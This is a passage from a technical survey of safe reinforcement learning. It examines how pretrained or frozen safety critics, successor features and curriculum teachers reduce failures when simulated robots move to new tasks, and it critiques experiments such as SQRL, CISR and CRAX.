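Another part of the paper implies that the critic is updated along with the policy. To show that every intermediate policy is safe, Srinivasan and colleagues mask each one with "the current safety critic", computed by evaluating that policy. A frozen critic would still be evaluating the pretrained policy, so the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. If the critic was frozen, the experiments show what pretraining alone can do, but if it kept learning, some of the safety may have come from what it learned from failures on the target task.

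Evidence from Recovery RL, a related method that does update its critic, suggests that the updates may matter less than the pretraining. When Thananjeyan and colleagues switched off updates to both the critic and the recovery policy in one simulated task, performance dropped much less than when they skipped pretraining.

### The simulated tasks

| Task | Failure | Pretraining task | Target task | Maximum steps per episode | Pretraining steps |
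|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Falling into lava | See below | Reach a fixed goal | 30 | 50,000 |
| Faster walking | Falling over | Walk at 0.3 m/s | Walk at 0.4 m/s | 500 | 500,000 |
| Walking with more grip | Falling over | Normal foot friction | Friction 25% higher | 500 | 500,000 |
| Cube rotation | Dropping the cube | Quarter turn | Quarter turn plus an eighth | 100 | 1,000,000 |

In the navigation task, called "drunk spider", random noise disturbs every move. A narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight to the goal, and a longer route goes around the pits. Srinivasan and colleagues do not specify how the pretraining version differs from the target version when they describe the environments, so it is hard to tell how much transfer this task involves.

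The walking robot is a simulated Minitaur, a small quadruped. It is rewarded for matching the desired speed, with a small penalty for jerky actions. (The formula in the appendix adds the speed error instead of subtracting it. This is presumably a misprint, since it would reward the robot for missing the desired speed.) The hand has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. In pretraining it learns to turn the cube by 90 degrees in one of four directions, and in the target task it has to turn the cube by 135 degrees.

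The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. The safety discount is 0.65 for navigation instead of the default 0.7.

The main comparison is with SAC alone, which goes through the same pretraining and fine-tuning without a safety critic. There are four other baselines:

- Worst Cases Policy Gradients learns a distribution of possible returns and optimises for the bad ones.
- Ensemble SAC trains ten critics of reward to get a cautious estimate.
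- Constrained Policy Optimization adds a safety constraint to the policy's objective.
- A risk-sensitive method based on Geibel and Wysotzki starts from SQRL's own pretrained policy and uses the safety critic's estimate as a penalty.

The methods SQRL was compared with all had a pretraining phase too, which makes the comparison much fairer than one against agents trained from scratch.

### Results

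In the navigation task, every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL stayed safe while learning, with falls about 1% of the time. On the faster-walking task, the robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and roughly three times as often with SAC alone. SQRL also achieved better final walking performance.

A fall rate of 5% still means many falls. Fine-tuning lasts 500,000 steps by default and an episode has at most 500, so there are at least 1,000 episodes. If the rate is the share of episodes with a fall, the robot fell at least 50 times with SQRL, compared with about 150 with SAC. Even 50 falls could easily be too many for an expensive physical robot.

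SQRL also made learning to walk faster and steadier. SAC's performance repeatedly collapsed when it tried a new policy that made the robot fall, because a fall ends the episode and stops further reward. A robot that stays upright collects more reward and more data from each episode, so in this task safer policies usually perform better too.

Safety and performance conflict more on the cube task. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but SAC was better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute SQRL's weaker turning to an overly cautious safety policy. A hand that barely moves the cube will rarely drop it, so fewer drops alone don't show that the critic could tell good rotations from bad ones.

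The caution has several possible causes. The critic learned on quarter turns, so its data may include few states in which the cube has turned further, which would make its values there unreliable. Pretraining also leaves overestimates of danger uncorrected, as described above, and they persist because the critic is then frozen. When all the candidate actions exceed the threshold, the agent takes the lowest-risk one, which tends to hold the cube steady when the task requires movement. The experiments do not separate these effects.

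### Changing the threshold

Srinivasan and colleagues used the navigation task to check whether the threshold controls how much risk the agent takes. They raised the noise from its default of 0.1 to 0.2 and compared two thresholds. With a threshold of 0.05, the agent took the long way around the lava. With a threshold of 0.2, it went straight between the pits. The behaviour was consistent over multiple trials.

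So the critic rated the bridge as riskier than the detour, and the agent responded to the threshold as expected. But the test does not show that an agent with a threshold of 0.2 falls 20% of the time, or at any other particular rate, because the critic's values are discounted and the test compared example paths rather than measured failure rates.

Raising the threshold after pretraining may also make the critic's risk estimates too low. In principle, SQRL's critic evaluates a policy masked at a particular threshold. If the designer pretrains at 0.05 and then raises the threshold to 0.2, the agent will take later risks that the critic's estimates do not include.

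### Updating the critic on recent data

Another experiment compared the walking robot with and without online training of the critic, at a threshold of 0.15. With online training, the robot's failure rate during pretraining was steadier and lower on average. The robot also earned significantly more reward during fine-tuning, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to the critic being less pessimistic.

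This experiment most likely tests the small buffer of recent episodes. According to the plot's caption, the online training happens during pretraining, and elsewhere in the appendix "online" refers to that buffer. If so, the result supports the argument that old data make the critic too pessimistic, at least for one robot, but it has no bearing on whether a critic should keep learning after transfer.

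### Changing the physics

Srinivasan and colleagues conclude from the walking task with 25% more foot friction that the method works even when the dynamics change. This is a fairly mild test because more grip makes a foot less likely to slip, although it may also make it easier to trip. A slippery floor would be a more worrying change for a critic trained on a normal one.

In an additional run, they randomised the foot friction and the masses of the robot's body and legs. They report that the agent could still learn safely, and suggest using SQRL to transfer from simulation to real robots, but they don't give a failure rate for this run. They also don't make clear whether they randomised these properties during pretraining. If they did, the critic had already learned from a range of frictions and masses, so the run would test its accuracy over a wider set of conditions rather than its transfer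 to new ones.

### What the baselines can isolate

SQRL as a whole reduces failures compared with SAC, but the two agents differ in several ways. On the target task, SQRL's agent has a mask and a penalty. It also starts from a safer policy, because the critic already restricted it during pretraining. Some of the reduction in falls could therefore remain even if the critic were removed before fine-tuning.

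The risk-sensitive baseline is more informative because it starts from the same policy and uses the critic's estimate as a penalty, without the mask. SQRL dropped the cube less often than this baseline, which suggests that the mask reduced drops beyond what a good starting policy and a penalty would achieve alone.

The biggest omission from the experiments is a comparison with a safety critic that starts untrained on the target task. Without it, we can't separate the benefit of pretraining the critic from the benefit of having one at all. An untrained critic would presumably do badly at first, since it has no failures to learn from, but it might catch up quickly.

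*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) includes such a comparison for an ordinary critic, which estimates success at the task instead of danger. The researchers pretrained the critic on 64 tasks and tested it on scenes and objects it had not encountered. At first, the robot succeeded much more often with this critic than with one trained from scratch. The gap closed after one round of further training, and the pretrained critic did worse from then on. The researchers suggest that it may have lost some of its ability to learn from new data, but they do not establish the cause.

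Pretraining a safety critic could still be worthwhile if it followed the same pattern, because the critic is supposed to prevent the early failures. The result is more a reason not to assume that pretrained parameters remain an advantage later.

The changes between tasks are also small. The robot walks a third faster and the cube turns 50% further, while the body and the definition of failure stay the same. A robot that speeds up to 0.4 m/s passes through the speeds it practised in pretraining, so the critic should have been trained on data relevant to much of the new task. Walking backwards or climbing stairs would be a harder test of how well the pretraining data covers a new task.

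The main results exclude failures during pretraining. Srinivasan and colleagues plot these separately and find that SQRL reduces them too. Excluding them is reasonable if pretraining happens in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. It would be misleading if the robot had to pretrain in the real world, even slowly or with a person watching, because pretraining lasts as long as fine-tuning for the walking robot and twice as long as the default fine-tuning for the cube.

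The paper also leaves unclear whether results on the target task influenced the tuning. It recommends choosing the threshold and discount during pretraining, but reports choosing the hyperparameters by cross-validation without specifying which task was used. If target-task results did influence the choice, a designer who must avoid failures on that task might not find equally good settings.

### Tests by other researchers

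SQRL influenced later safety filters, including the one in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024). Other researchers tested its parts on simpler problems and got less encouraging results.

Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, tested SQRL's critic-training rule on two problems where they could calculate the correct answer. In one, a particle on a line has limited acceleration and must stay between two walls. In the other, a car moves at constant speed and must be able to steer into a circle. They trained each critic on data from a random policy and measured how well it separated safe states from unsafe ones.

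SQRL's rule did reasonably well on the particle but poorly on the car. Even on the particle, its accuracy depended heavily on the cut-off. These problems are deterministic, so every safe state should have a value of exactly 0 under the best safety policy. The trained network gave some safe states higher values, and no theory determines where the cut-off should be in that case. A safety discount of 0.9 also worked better than SQRL's default of 0.7.

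A rule based on the distance to failure was nearly perfect on both problems, although it used more information than SQRL's critic, which is trained only on whether a failure occurred. Where a robot can measure its distance to an obstacle, it makes sense to use that measurement, but there may be no equally obvious distance to measure for dropping a cube.

Chen and colleagues also tried the rule from *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, a method from the same month as SQRL that, unlike SQRL, deliberately overestimates the risk. This rule consistently separated the states less well than SQRL's, and it worked best at the least conservative setting they tried. This supports the worry about pessimistic critics, although a critic that classifies states less accurately might still lead to fewer accidents.

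Luo and Ma (2021) compared complete methods, including SQRL and SAC, on four pole-balancing tasks in *Learning Barrier Certificates*. They gave SQRL 40,000 recorded steps for pretraining, half from a random policy and half from a safe one, and did not count the failures in those data. SAC started from a safe policy and received a penalty of 30 for each violation. On three of the tasks, SQRL had about as many unsafe episodes as SAC. On the fourth, Swing, SAC had fewer unsafe episodes and SQRL failed to learn the task.

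The tasks themselves may be part of the explanation. In Swing, the reward grows with the angle of the pole, but the episode ends in failure if the pole tilts more than 86 degrees, so the best policy has to operate close to that limit. In the Minitaur task, just staying upright increases the reward.

The settings probably also mattered. Luo and Ma used a threshold of 0.5 and a safety discount of 0.6, which they had selected for Recovery RL. With these settings, an action that leads to certain failure in two steps has a value of only 0.36, so the mask allows it. The value exceeds 0.5 only when the pole is one step from failing, and by then its momentum may make the fall unavoidable.

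Luo and Ma's test does not replicate the original transfer experiments, because the recorded data came from the same physical system and the test omitted SQRL's interactive pretraining phase. It does show that SQRL can be sensitive to its settings. Luo and Ma found the penalty weight ν very important and chose it by trying five values on Swing, the task on which SQRL still did badly.

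## Experiments where the task changes and the physics does not

To test whether a safety critic transfers to a new task, an experimenter can change only the reward and keep the robot, its physics and the definition of failure fixed. SQRL's experiments mostly did this, but their task policy started as a copy of the pretrained policy, so some of the safety may have come from that policy rather than the critic. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues train the new task policy from scratch, so all of the agent's initial caution comes from a frozen safety policy and its frozen critics.

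### A frozen safety policy and a new task policy

The experiments used two simulated systems in which doing nothing leads to failure. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole and fails if it moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre of its track or the pole tilts more than about 23 degrees. In the other system, a Skydio X2 drone has to stay inside a box-shaped region without rolling or pitching too far.

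During pretraining, the safety policy receives a reward of 1 for every step in a comfortable region, for example with the pole nearly upright and the cart nearly still. The simulator can start an episode in any state, so the safety policy trains on recovering from many situations. On the target task, a new policy has to reach randomly chosen positions and receives a reward only when it arrives.

The critics here don't estimate a failure probability. The main one estimates how many steps the safety policy needs to return to the comfortable region. If the policy gets there after T steps and stays, its discounted reward is x = γᵀ/(1 − γ), so

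T = log((1 − γ)x) / log γ

With γ = 0.99, a value of 50 means a recovery time of 69 steps. A long recovery time is a sign of danger, and in an unrecoverable state the correct time is infinite. But a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar states, so it may predict a short recovery time for an unrecoverable state that is close to a recoverable one. To catch such cases, a reachability critic predicts how close the safety policy will come to the failure boundary. If the predicted margin is too small, the method sets the recovery time to 500 steps, the length of a full episode.

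Both kinds of critic are distributional, which means they predict a range of outcomes instead of an average. Each network outputs 25 quantiles, values that divide the possible outcomes into equally likely parts, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use only the mean of the worst 10%. Suppose the safety policy recovers in 20 steps nine times out of ten, but needs 120 steps the tenth time. The average is 30 steps, which looks harmless, but the mean of the worst 10% is 120 steps.

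On CartPole, the safety policy takes control when the estimated recovery time for its own action exceeds 70 steps. It hands control back when the estimate for the task policy's proposed action drops to 30 steps. The second threshold is lower because the researchers trust the task policy less.

Unlike masking, this rule doesn't veto individual dangerous actions that the task policy proposes, because it evaluates only the safety policy's action while the task policy is in control. It reacts once the state itself has become hard to recover from, and by then there may not be enough time left. This difference matters for the failures described below.

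In 12 CartPole runs of 500,000 steps each, the agent failed at most 27 times per run. A standard goal-reaching method with no safety mechanism failed hundreds of times. In nine drone runs of a million steps each, the agent failed at most 7 times per run. Some runs on each system had no failures. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so the worst runs failed in no more than 2.7% of episodes on CartPole and 0.35% with the drone.

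The drone reached its goals almost as often as with the standard method, though less consistently. On CartPole the success rate was about 70%, compared with 98% for the standard method. Much of the drop came from goals near the ends of the track, where the safety policy took over before the cart could arrive. Because the critic was frozen, it couldn't learn that these goals were reachable.

The standard method had neither pretraining nor a critic, so the comparison measures their combined benefit. As with SQRL, no experiment compares the pretrained critic with one that starts untrained on the target task. The counts also leave out failures during pretraining, which took at least 2 million steps.

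The choice of thresholds had a large effect. With both set to 30 steps on CartPole, the agent did not fail in any run, but it reached few goals. With both set to 70, it reached more goals but failed far more often. The drone worked best with equal thresholds of 10 steps, and unequal ones made it less stable. The best use of the reachability critic also differed between the two systems. On CartPole, the critic helped most when the researchers used it both to train the safety policy and to decide when to switch. The drone had the fewest failures when they used the critic only for switching. A designer who can't tolerate failures on the target task would have to choose the thresholds and the critic's role in a simulator.

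### How pretraining limits a frozen critic

The 12 CartPole runs used four safety policies, which differed only in the random seed for pretraining. One policy led to no failures in any of its three runs, while the worst led to more than 25. The same pretraining procedure can therefore produce a good safety policy or a poor one, though four policies are too few to estimate how often it goes badly.

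With the 70 and 30 thresholds, every CartPole failure happened while the safety policy was in control. The critics had detected the danger, but too late. Before a typical failure, the five networks that estimate recovery time disagreed strongly. Networks that start from different random parameters usually agree where they have had plenty of data, so the disagreement suggests that pretraining rarely visited those states. The task policy has a different aim and takes the cart to states where the safety policy had little training.

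Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest treating disagreement among the five networks as a sign of risk, or continuing to train the safety policy on the target task, but they tested neither. Disagreement could provide a warning before the first failure, but it would not help where all five networks make the same mistake.

*Learning on Safe Value Functions* (Tseng, 2021), a master's student's project report from Aachen, describes similar failures. Tseng pretrained an agent with no reward except a penalty for failure and SAC's bonus for varied actions. In theory, if the penalty is large enough, every safe action has a positive value and every action that leads inevitably to failure has a negative one, so zero is a natural threshold. The proof assumes that the bonus is always positive, which isn't guaranteed for continuous actions. On the new task, the agent uses the pretrained safe set to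 mask actions, and its policy and value function start as copies of the pretrained ones.

The pretrained agent never failed in 50 runs with a simulated hovering craft that can only move up and down. The same algorithm without pretraining had a failure rate of 0.08%. On a pole-balancing task, pretraining reduced the failure rate from 70% to 3% over 10 runs. Tseng describes this as 33 times lower, but the figures in the report's table give a factor of 22. The remaining failures began when the cart accelerated right, towards its new goal, into states it had seldom or never visited in pretraining.

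The hovering craft's perfect record is partly due to a shortcut. When no action looked safe, the program recorded an imaginary failure and restarted the simulation without acting. A real robot about to fall cannot restart. This is also a student project on two small simulations, so it adds only a little evidence that a frozen critic can work, but its failures fit the pattern in the larger study.

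### Frozen against fine-tuned

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* compares freezing and fine-tuning directly, although it uses learned risk to inform the policy, not to filter its actions. From a given state, its model predicts how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state, expressed as probabilities over four-step intervals up to a horizon of 80 steps. The policy receives these probabilities along with its ordinary observations and learns how to use them. Because nothing blocks an action outright, the policy can learn to compensate for a misleading prediction.

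The researchers pretrained the model on PointButton, a simulated task in which a small robot must press buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards and moving objects. In the target task, PointGoal, the robot must reach a position without touching hazards. Observations in the two tasks normally differ in size, so the researchers merged the robot's object sensors into one that gives the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

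A new policy learned the target task faster and came within the safety limit sooner with the frozen model than with Constrained Policy Optimization alone. However, a model trained from scratch on PointGoal led to better final performance, which the researchers attribute to the different distribution of unsafe states in the two tasks. Fine-tuning the model gave about the same final performance as training one from scratch, and the agent met the safety limit sooner.

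In another test, the researchers also transferred the policy. Learning was again faster with the frozen model than with the transferred policy alone, and fine-tuning further improved both speed and safety.

Fine-tuning was the better choice here, but the evidence is learning curves for one pair of tasks. Those tasks allow the agent to incur a cost of up to 10 in every episode, which gives the model many examples of danger to learn from. If one failure breaks the robot, the agent may never collect the data that made fine-tuning work. Recovery RL's test without online updates also suggests that pretraining provides most of the benefit.

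Freezing the pretrained model worked for one mild change in the safety requirement. The researchers pretrained the model under a cost limit of 10 and then trained agents on PointGoal under other limits. The frozen model still made learning faster, because it predicts how far away the unsafe states are, and that distance doesn't depend on how many visits to them the designer allows.

The experiments also compared different prediction targets for the model. Predicting a single failure probability for the current policy, much as an ordinary safety critic does, gave no improvement, since Constrained Policy Optimization already learns a similar estimate. Predicting a full distribution over the number of steps before failure helped, especially when the model learned from the data of several past policies. The general advice is to learn from all experience, but in practice the model's buffer has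 a fixed size and discards the oldest data, so the method is closer to SQRL's use of a small buffer than that advice suggests.

Fine-tuning has worked less well for critics that predict reward. The pretrained critic in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* helped only at first and then fell behind one trained from scratch. A safety critic might avoid this because the failures it predicts stay the same when the task changes, but no study described here compares a pretrained safety critic with one trained from scratch for long enough to find out.

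The same study also shows that transfer depends heavily on which tasks are used for pretraining. In one method, the robot's policy stays fixed and the critic picks the most promising of 32 proposed actions. A critic trained on lifting spatulas helped the robot lift knives more than a critic trained on boxes did. For wine bottles, the success rate rose from 24% to 44%, mainly once the training tasks included similar shapes such as soap dispensers. On a second benchmark, where the tasks had little in common, training on up to 64 of them brought no improvement on unseen tasks, so pretraining on many tasks does not guarantee coverage of new ones.

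### Training the task policy inside the filter

A designer could also train a task policy without a filter and add the filter just before deployment. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Turning Safety into Competence* with two simulated four-legged robots playing a touchdown game. Each robot tries to reach the other's line first and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

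They first trained a critic and a fallback policy, with no reward for winning, against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the task policies with this filter switched on. At each step, the filter searches for an action that the critic accepts and that is as close as possible to the proposed one. If it finds none, it uses the fallback policy.

For comparison, they trained four standard kinds of policy without the filter. Training ended the episode at each violation for one, subtracted a penalty from the reward for another, and enforced a limit on violations for the other two. They tested each policy both as trained and with the same filter added afterwards. In the table, a safe game is one in which the robot committed no violations.

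| Training method | Games won | Safe games | Games won, filter added later | Safe games, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained inside the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Reward penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

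Adding the filter after training made every method safer, in one case as safe as the policy trained inside the filter, but did little to increase wins. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing actions that it had to override. In a second game, with one robot attacking and the other defending, adding the filter after training reduced the wins of three of the four methods. The win rate for early termination fell from 68% to 46%.

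This is good evidence for using the frozen critic from the first step of task training, as both SQRL and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues do. The policy then learns which of its plans the filter will interrupt. Wu and colleagues also noticed that feints and sudden turns appeared earlier in training with the filter, probably because the robot spent less time learning not to fall.

They extend the theorem of Oh and colleagues, that a perfect filter does not reduce reward, to two competing players. Suppose both players train inside perfect filters until neither can gain by changing policy. Then neither can gain by switching to any other safe policy, because the filter would leave that policy's actions unchanged and the player could have made the same gain during training. The theorem doesn't cover reckless opponents or imperfect filters, and the learned filter was far from perfect. The robot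 still committed a violation in 10% of games, which included games against opponents with no filter. In physical trials against a human, ten in each role, the robot avoided violations in eight as attacker and nine as defender.

The study is more a test of separating safety from the task than of reusing a filter repeatedly. Wu and colleagues don't report whether they used the same filter in both games, and they didn't try a filter that kept learning alongside the task policy.

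### Inferring danger from earlier tasks

Unlike the methods so far, the one in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) does not need a signal for when the agent has failed or come close. It starts from ordinary Q-functions, which predict reward, for several tasks the agent has already learned. An action that is bad for every known goal, such as walking into a wall, is probably bad for the next goal too.

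For each known task, they calculate how far an action's value falls short of the best action's value, as a fraction of the best value. If the best action is worth 0.8 and walking into a wall is worth 0.4, the score is 0.5. They average the scores over the tasks and multiply the average by a measure of how consistent the scores are. In practice, the average mostly determines the product, because even an action that scores 1 on one task and 0 on three others gets a consistency of 0.91 out of 1.

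Actions above a cut-off count as undesirable. The agent infers the reward each one received in the old tasks and learns a new Q-function, called the prior, from those rewards. When it explores the new task, it consults the prior with probability ρ and rejects any random action whose value under the prior is below average.

For a small environment with a finite list of actions, they derive how much this helps. Let n be the number of actions in a state, U the number of unsafe ones, and C the fraction of unsafe actions that the prior recognises. Compared with ordinary random exploration, the probability of an unsafe exploratory action is multiplied by

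1 − ρ(nC − U) / (n − U)

With four actions, one of them unsafe, C = 0.9 and ρ = 0.95, the factor is 0.18, so the agent takes 82% fewer unsafe exploratory actions. In a corner where three of the four actions are unsafe, the same prior gives a factor of 0.43. The derivation assumes the prior rules out U actions in total, so for every unsafe action it misses, it wrongly rejects a safe one. If it picked those actions at random, C would equal U/n and the factor would be 1, so the prior would give no benefit.

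The formula covers only random exploratory actions. The agent can still choose a dangerous action because it currently overestimates the reward, and the prior doesn't check those choices. "Unsafe" here means only that a perfectly learned prior would rate the action below average, whether or not it causes harm.

In a grid world with walls, Karimpanal and colleagues built the prior from four goals and tested it on a fifth. Agents with the prior hit walls less often than agents trained by the same algorithms without it. The prior also reduced collisions in a version of PointGoal with 12 hazards, in three runs. In that environment, a method that received an explicit signal for each violation was much safer still, but it learned the task poorly. Inferring danger from reward is therefore most useful when violations have not been recorded.

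They also moved the walls, which changes where some actions lead. On three altered maps, starting from the old prior reduced the initial error in learning a new one. On a fourth, where most obstacles had shifted by two cells, it slightly increased that error. They measured only prediction error, not collisions, so the test shows how quickly a prior can adapt but not how safe the agent is while the prior adapts.

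### When the definition of failure changes

If touching a shelf starts to count as a failure, a critic pretrained only on falls can't be adjusted to include it. The designer has to relabel the old data, if it includes shelf contacts, and retrain the critic.

Successor features avoid this by predicting the separate events that make up a cost. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, apply them to safety constraints. At each step the environment produces a list of features φ, and the cost is a weighted sum of them, φ · w. For a policy π, the successor features are the expected discounted totals of all the features:

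ψ(s,a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The expected discounted cost is then

Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w

In the example, suppose the two features are a fall and a shelf contact, and ψ = (0.05, 0.20) for some action. If only falls count, the weights are (1, 0) and the cost is 0.05. If both count, the weights are (1, 1) and the cost is 0.25, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 now blocks the action. The designer changes only the weights, without retraining anything.

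The result differs slightly from the value that a safety critic predicts, because successor features add up all the events, including repeated ones, while a safety critic stops at the first failure. The sum is therefore never lower than the discounted failure probability, and may be much higher for a robot that keeps brushing against a shelf. This error is normally on the side of caution. The sum can become an underestimate if pretraining episodes ended at an event that the new task permits, because the data then contain nothing about what happens afterwards. If nobody recorded shelf contacts as a feature, no choice of weights can recover them.

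The successor features also describe one particular policy, so they become outdated when the policy changes. Feng and colleagues handle this by keeping the successor features of several old policies. For each available action, they calculate the following score under every old policy and take the action with the highest score:

reward value + λ × safety value

The safety value is the discounted number of safe steps, and λ sets how much reward the agent will give up for safety. The method estimates λ from the old policies' values on the new task, before learning a new policy for it. If the policy with the best combined score for reward and safety isn't safe enough, λ rises. Otherwise it falls. The printed update rule uses the reward value where it should use the safety value, presumably a misprint. The paper also proves a bound on the loss from reusing old policies. The bound grows with the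 difference between the new task's weights and those of the closest old task, and with the error in λ.

They tested the method in a grid of four rooms with traps, on a simulated two-link arm that has to avoid certain regions, and on a robot navigating a room with unsafe areas. The method collected more reward and failed less often than two methods that learned each task without transfer. It also generally failed less often than two other methods based on successor features, one that subtracted costs from the reward and one that avoided uncertain outcomes. In the four rooms, estimating λ for the new task led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1.

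These experiments changed the goals and rewards between tasks, but not what counted as unsafe. The formula can evaluate a new cost without retraining, but the experiments don't test how accurate that evaluation is with learned features. The method also requires a finite set of actions, so Feng and colleagues had to divide the arm's continuous movements into discrete steps.

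## Pretraining by curriculum or with a guide policy

The frozen critics described above tended to fail in states the agent had rarely visited during pretraining. Researchers have tried two other ways to gather or reuse safe experience. In a curriculum, the agent practises on easier or better-protected versions of a task before the real one. In guided exploration, a policy that has already learned to move around safely helps a new agent learn the target task. Both approaches normally transfer a policy or a training schedule rather than a safety critic.

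*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) divides curriculum learning into creating tasks, ordering them, and transferring knowledge from one to the next. SQRL pairs an easy task with a hard one, which is a two-step curriculum.

### A teacher that resets the student

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) present CISR, a method in which a teacher program supervises a learning agent, the student. The student trains on its final task from the start, and only the teacher's protection changes. They compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels and later with an adult ready to catch the child.

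The teacher has a fixed set of interventions, each with some trigger states and a rule for where to put the student when it enters one. The student can't see which states are triggers. It earns no reward on a step where the teacher intervenes, and the training algorithm penalises it for needing too many interventions. The teacher doesn't need to be able to do the task, but the designer has to supply interventions that work, such as a controller that stops a drone from stalling. The trigger states therefore serve the same purpose as a safety critic, except that a person specifies them.

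If the trigger states include every failed state, and no single step from outside them can lead to failure, the student is safe during training whatever it does. Turchetta and colleagues also prove a result about what happens once the teacher is gone. Until the student first enters a trigger state, it behaves the same with or without supervision. Any failure on its own must therefore either follow a visit to a trigger state or be one that the teacher could not have prevented, so

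failures per episode alone ≤ rescues per episode + failures per episode under supervision

A student that needs 0.05 rescues per episode and never fails under supervision will fail in at most 5% of episodes on its own.

### Learning the schedule

The teacher chooses which interventions to use and when to switch between them. It switches when the student's average reward is high enough and its rate of violations is low enough. A schedule with K switches has K + 1 interventions and two thresholds per switch, or 3K + 1 numbers. CISR chooses these numbers by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next schedule to try. Each trial trains new students from scratch.

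A student keeps its policy and value function when the intervention changes, but only the schedule transfers to the next generation of students. The value function combines reward with a penalty for violations, so it isn't a separate safety critic.

The first test was Frozen Lake, a 10 × 10 grid where the student has to reach a goal without falling into the water. The student slips sideways on 20% of its moves. When it comes within one or two cells of danger, two soft resets return it to where it was one step earlier. A hard reset returns it to the start. Every student trained for 110,000 steps.

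| Supervision during training | Success rate alone | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned schedule | 96% | 0 |
| Soft reset at one cell | 85% | 0 |
| Soft reset at two cells | 83% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
| Bandit teacher | 57% | 0 |
| None | 77% | 3,076 |

The learned schedule starts with a soft reset and later switches to the hard one. Students given only the hard reset never explored far enough to find the goal, while those given only a soft reset found it but got used to recovering from mistakes that would be fatal without the teacher. The bandit teacher, an earlier method, has to try out the interventions again with each student.

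The second test was Lunar Lander, in which a spaceship has to land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that it can't sense. The teacher brings the ship to rest when it reaches the edge of a funnel-shaped region above the pad, which can be narrow or wide. The best schedule started with the narrow funnel. Turchetta and colleagues also tested whether a schedule transfers by using it to train students with noisy position sensors or a smaller network.

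| Student | Success, learned schedule | Training failures | Success, no teacher | Training failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 1.7 | 89% | 1,251 |
| Noisy sensors | 83% | 2.6 | 86% | 1,696 |
| Smaller network | 92% | 1.9 | 95% | 1,175 |

The schedule transferred well, but the interventions prevented the crashes. Students that trained with only one of the two funnels also had very few failures, between 0.9 and 4.2 on average, but their success rates were only 63% to 82%. The reused schedule therefore mostly improves how well the student learns the task. The noisy students also trained for a third longer than the others, and their teacher still had exact positions.

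Learning a schedule takes a lot of training. In Lunar Lander it took 14 trials with 10 students each, or 210 million steps, compared with 1.5 million for one student. Students can also crash during this process, because the experiments scored each one without supervision after it finished training. Learning a schedule makes sense only if the designer reuses it many times or learns it in a simulator.

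Other methods avoid training a teacher in advance. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts the agent's safety budget during training, using rules of thumb to set the parameters. *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) adapts the curriculum to each agent's performance and changes the environment only slightly at each stage so that knowledge carries over more easily.

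### Graded tasks in CRAX

CISR changes the protection around one task. The benchmark *CRAX* instead has three levels of difficulty for each task, and its researchers tested whether practising on the lower levels helps on the highest. They compared three ways to spend a training budget, which is 500 million steps in the benchmark's standard set-up:

- Direct training spends all of it on Level 3.
- The curriculum spends a third on each level in turn and carries over the agent's parameters.
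- The transfer test spends half on Level 3 with an algorithm that ignores safety, then uses the resulting policy to initialise a safe algorithm for the other half.

A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. The table's last column gives the Level 3 cost of a policy trained for the full budget without regard to safety.

| Task | Change from Level 1 to Level 3 | Curriculum | Transfer from unconstrained policy | Unconstrained cost |
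|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 12 hazards to 20 | No gain | No gain | 193 |
| Reacher Reach | 4 hazards to 10 | Gain for all methods but one | All methods but one over the limit | 106 |
| Humanoid Height | Height limit from 1.30 m to 1.00 m | Gain | No gain | 54 |
| Walker Pathway | Largest gap between hazards from 6 m to 2 m | Gain | Gain | 37 |

The curriculum seems to help where direct training makes the agent too cautious. On Walker Pathway, PPO-Lagrangian, a standard safe algorithm, earned a reward of 8,974 at Level 1 but only 2,076 at Level 3. Its cost at Level 3 was 14.8, so it left much of its safety budget unused. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* explains that heavy penalties for early violations can trap an agent in cautious behaviour and keep it from finding risky but rewarding states. An agent that has already learned to walk between widely spaced hazards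 is less likely to get stuck.

Point Goal may be an exception because its levels do not get steadily harder. Level 2 has fewer hazards that the robot can pass through, but adds solid ones. Three of the seven safe algorithms earned more reward on Level 3 than on Level 1 when trained directly, so Level 1 was hardly an easier starting point for them.

The last column may explain the transfer results. Transfer helped only on Walker Pathway, where the unconstrained policy's cost was closest to the limit. In Reacher, where a two-link arm has to reach a target without touching hazards, the unconstrained policy's cost was more than four times the limit, so the safe algorithm had to unlearn much of the inherited policy. It presumably also had to learn to estimate future cost from scratch, since the first algorithm ignored cost. Four tasks are too few to confirm this explanation, but the result is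 a reason for caution about pretraining for skill and adding safety later.

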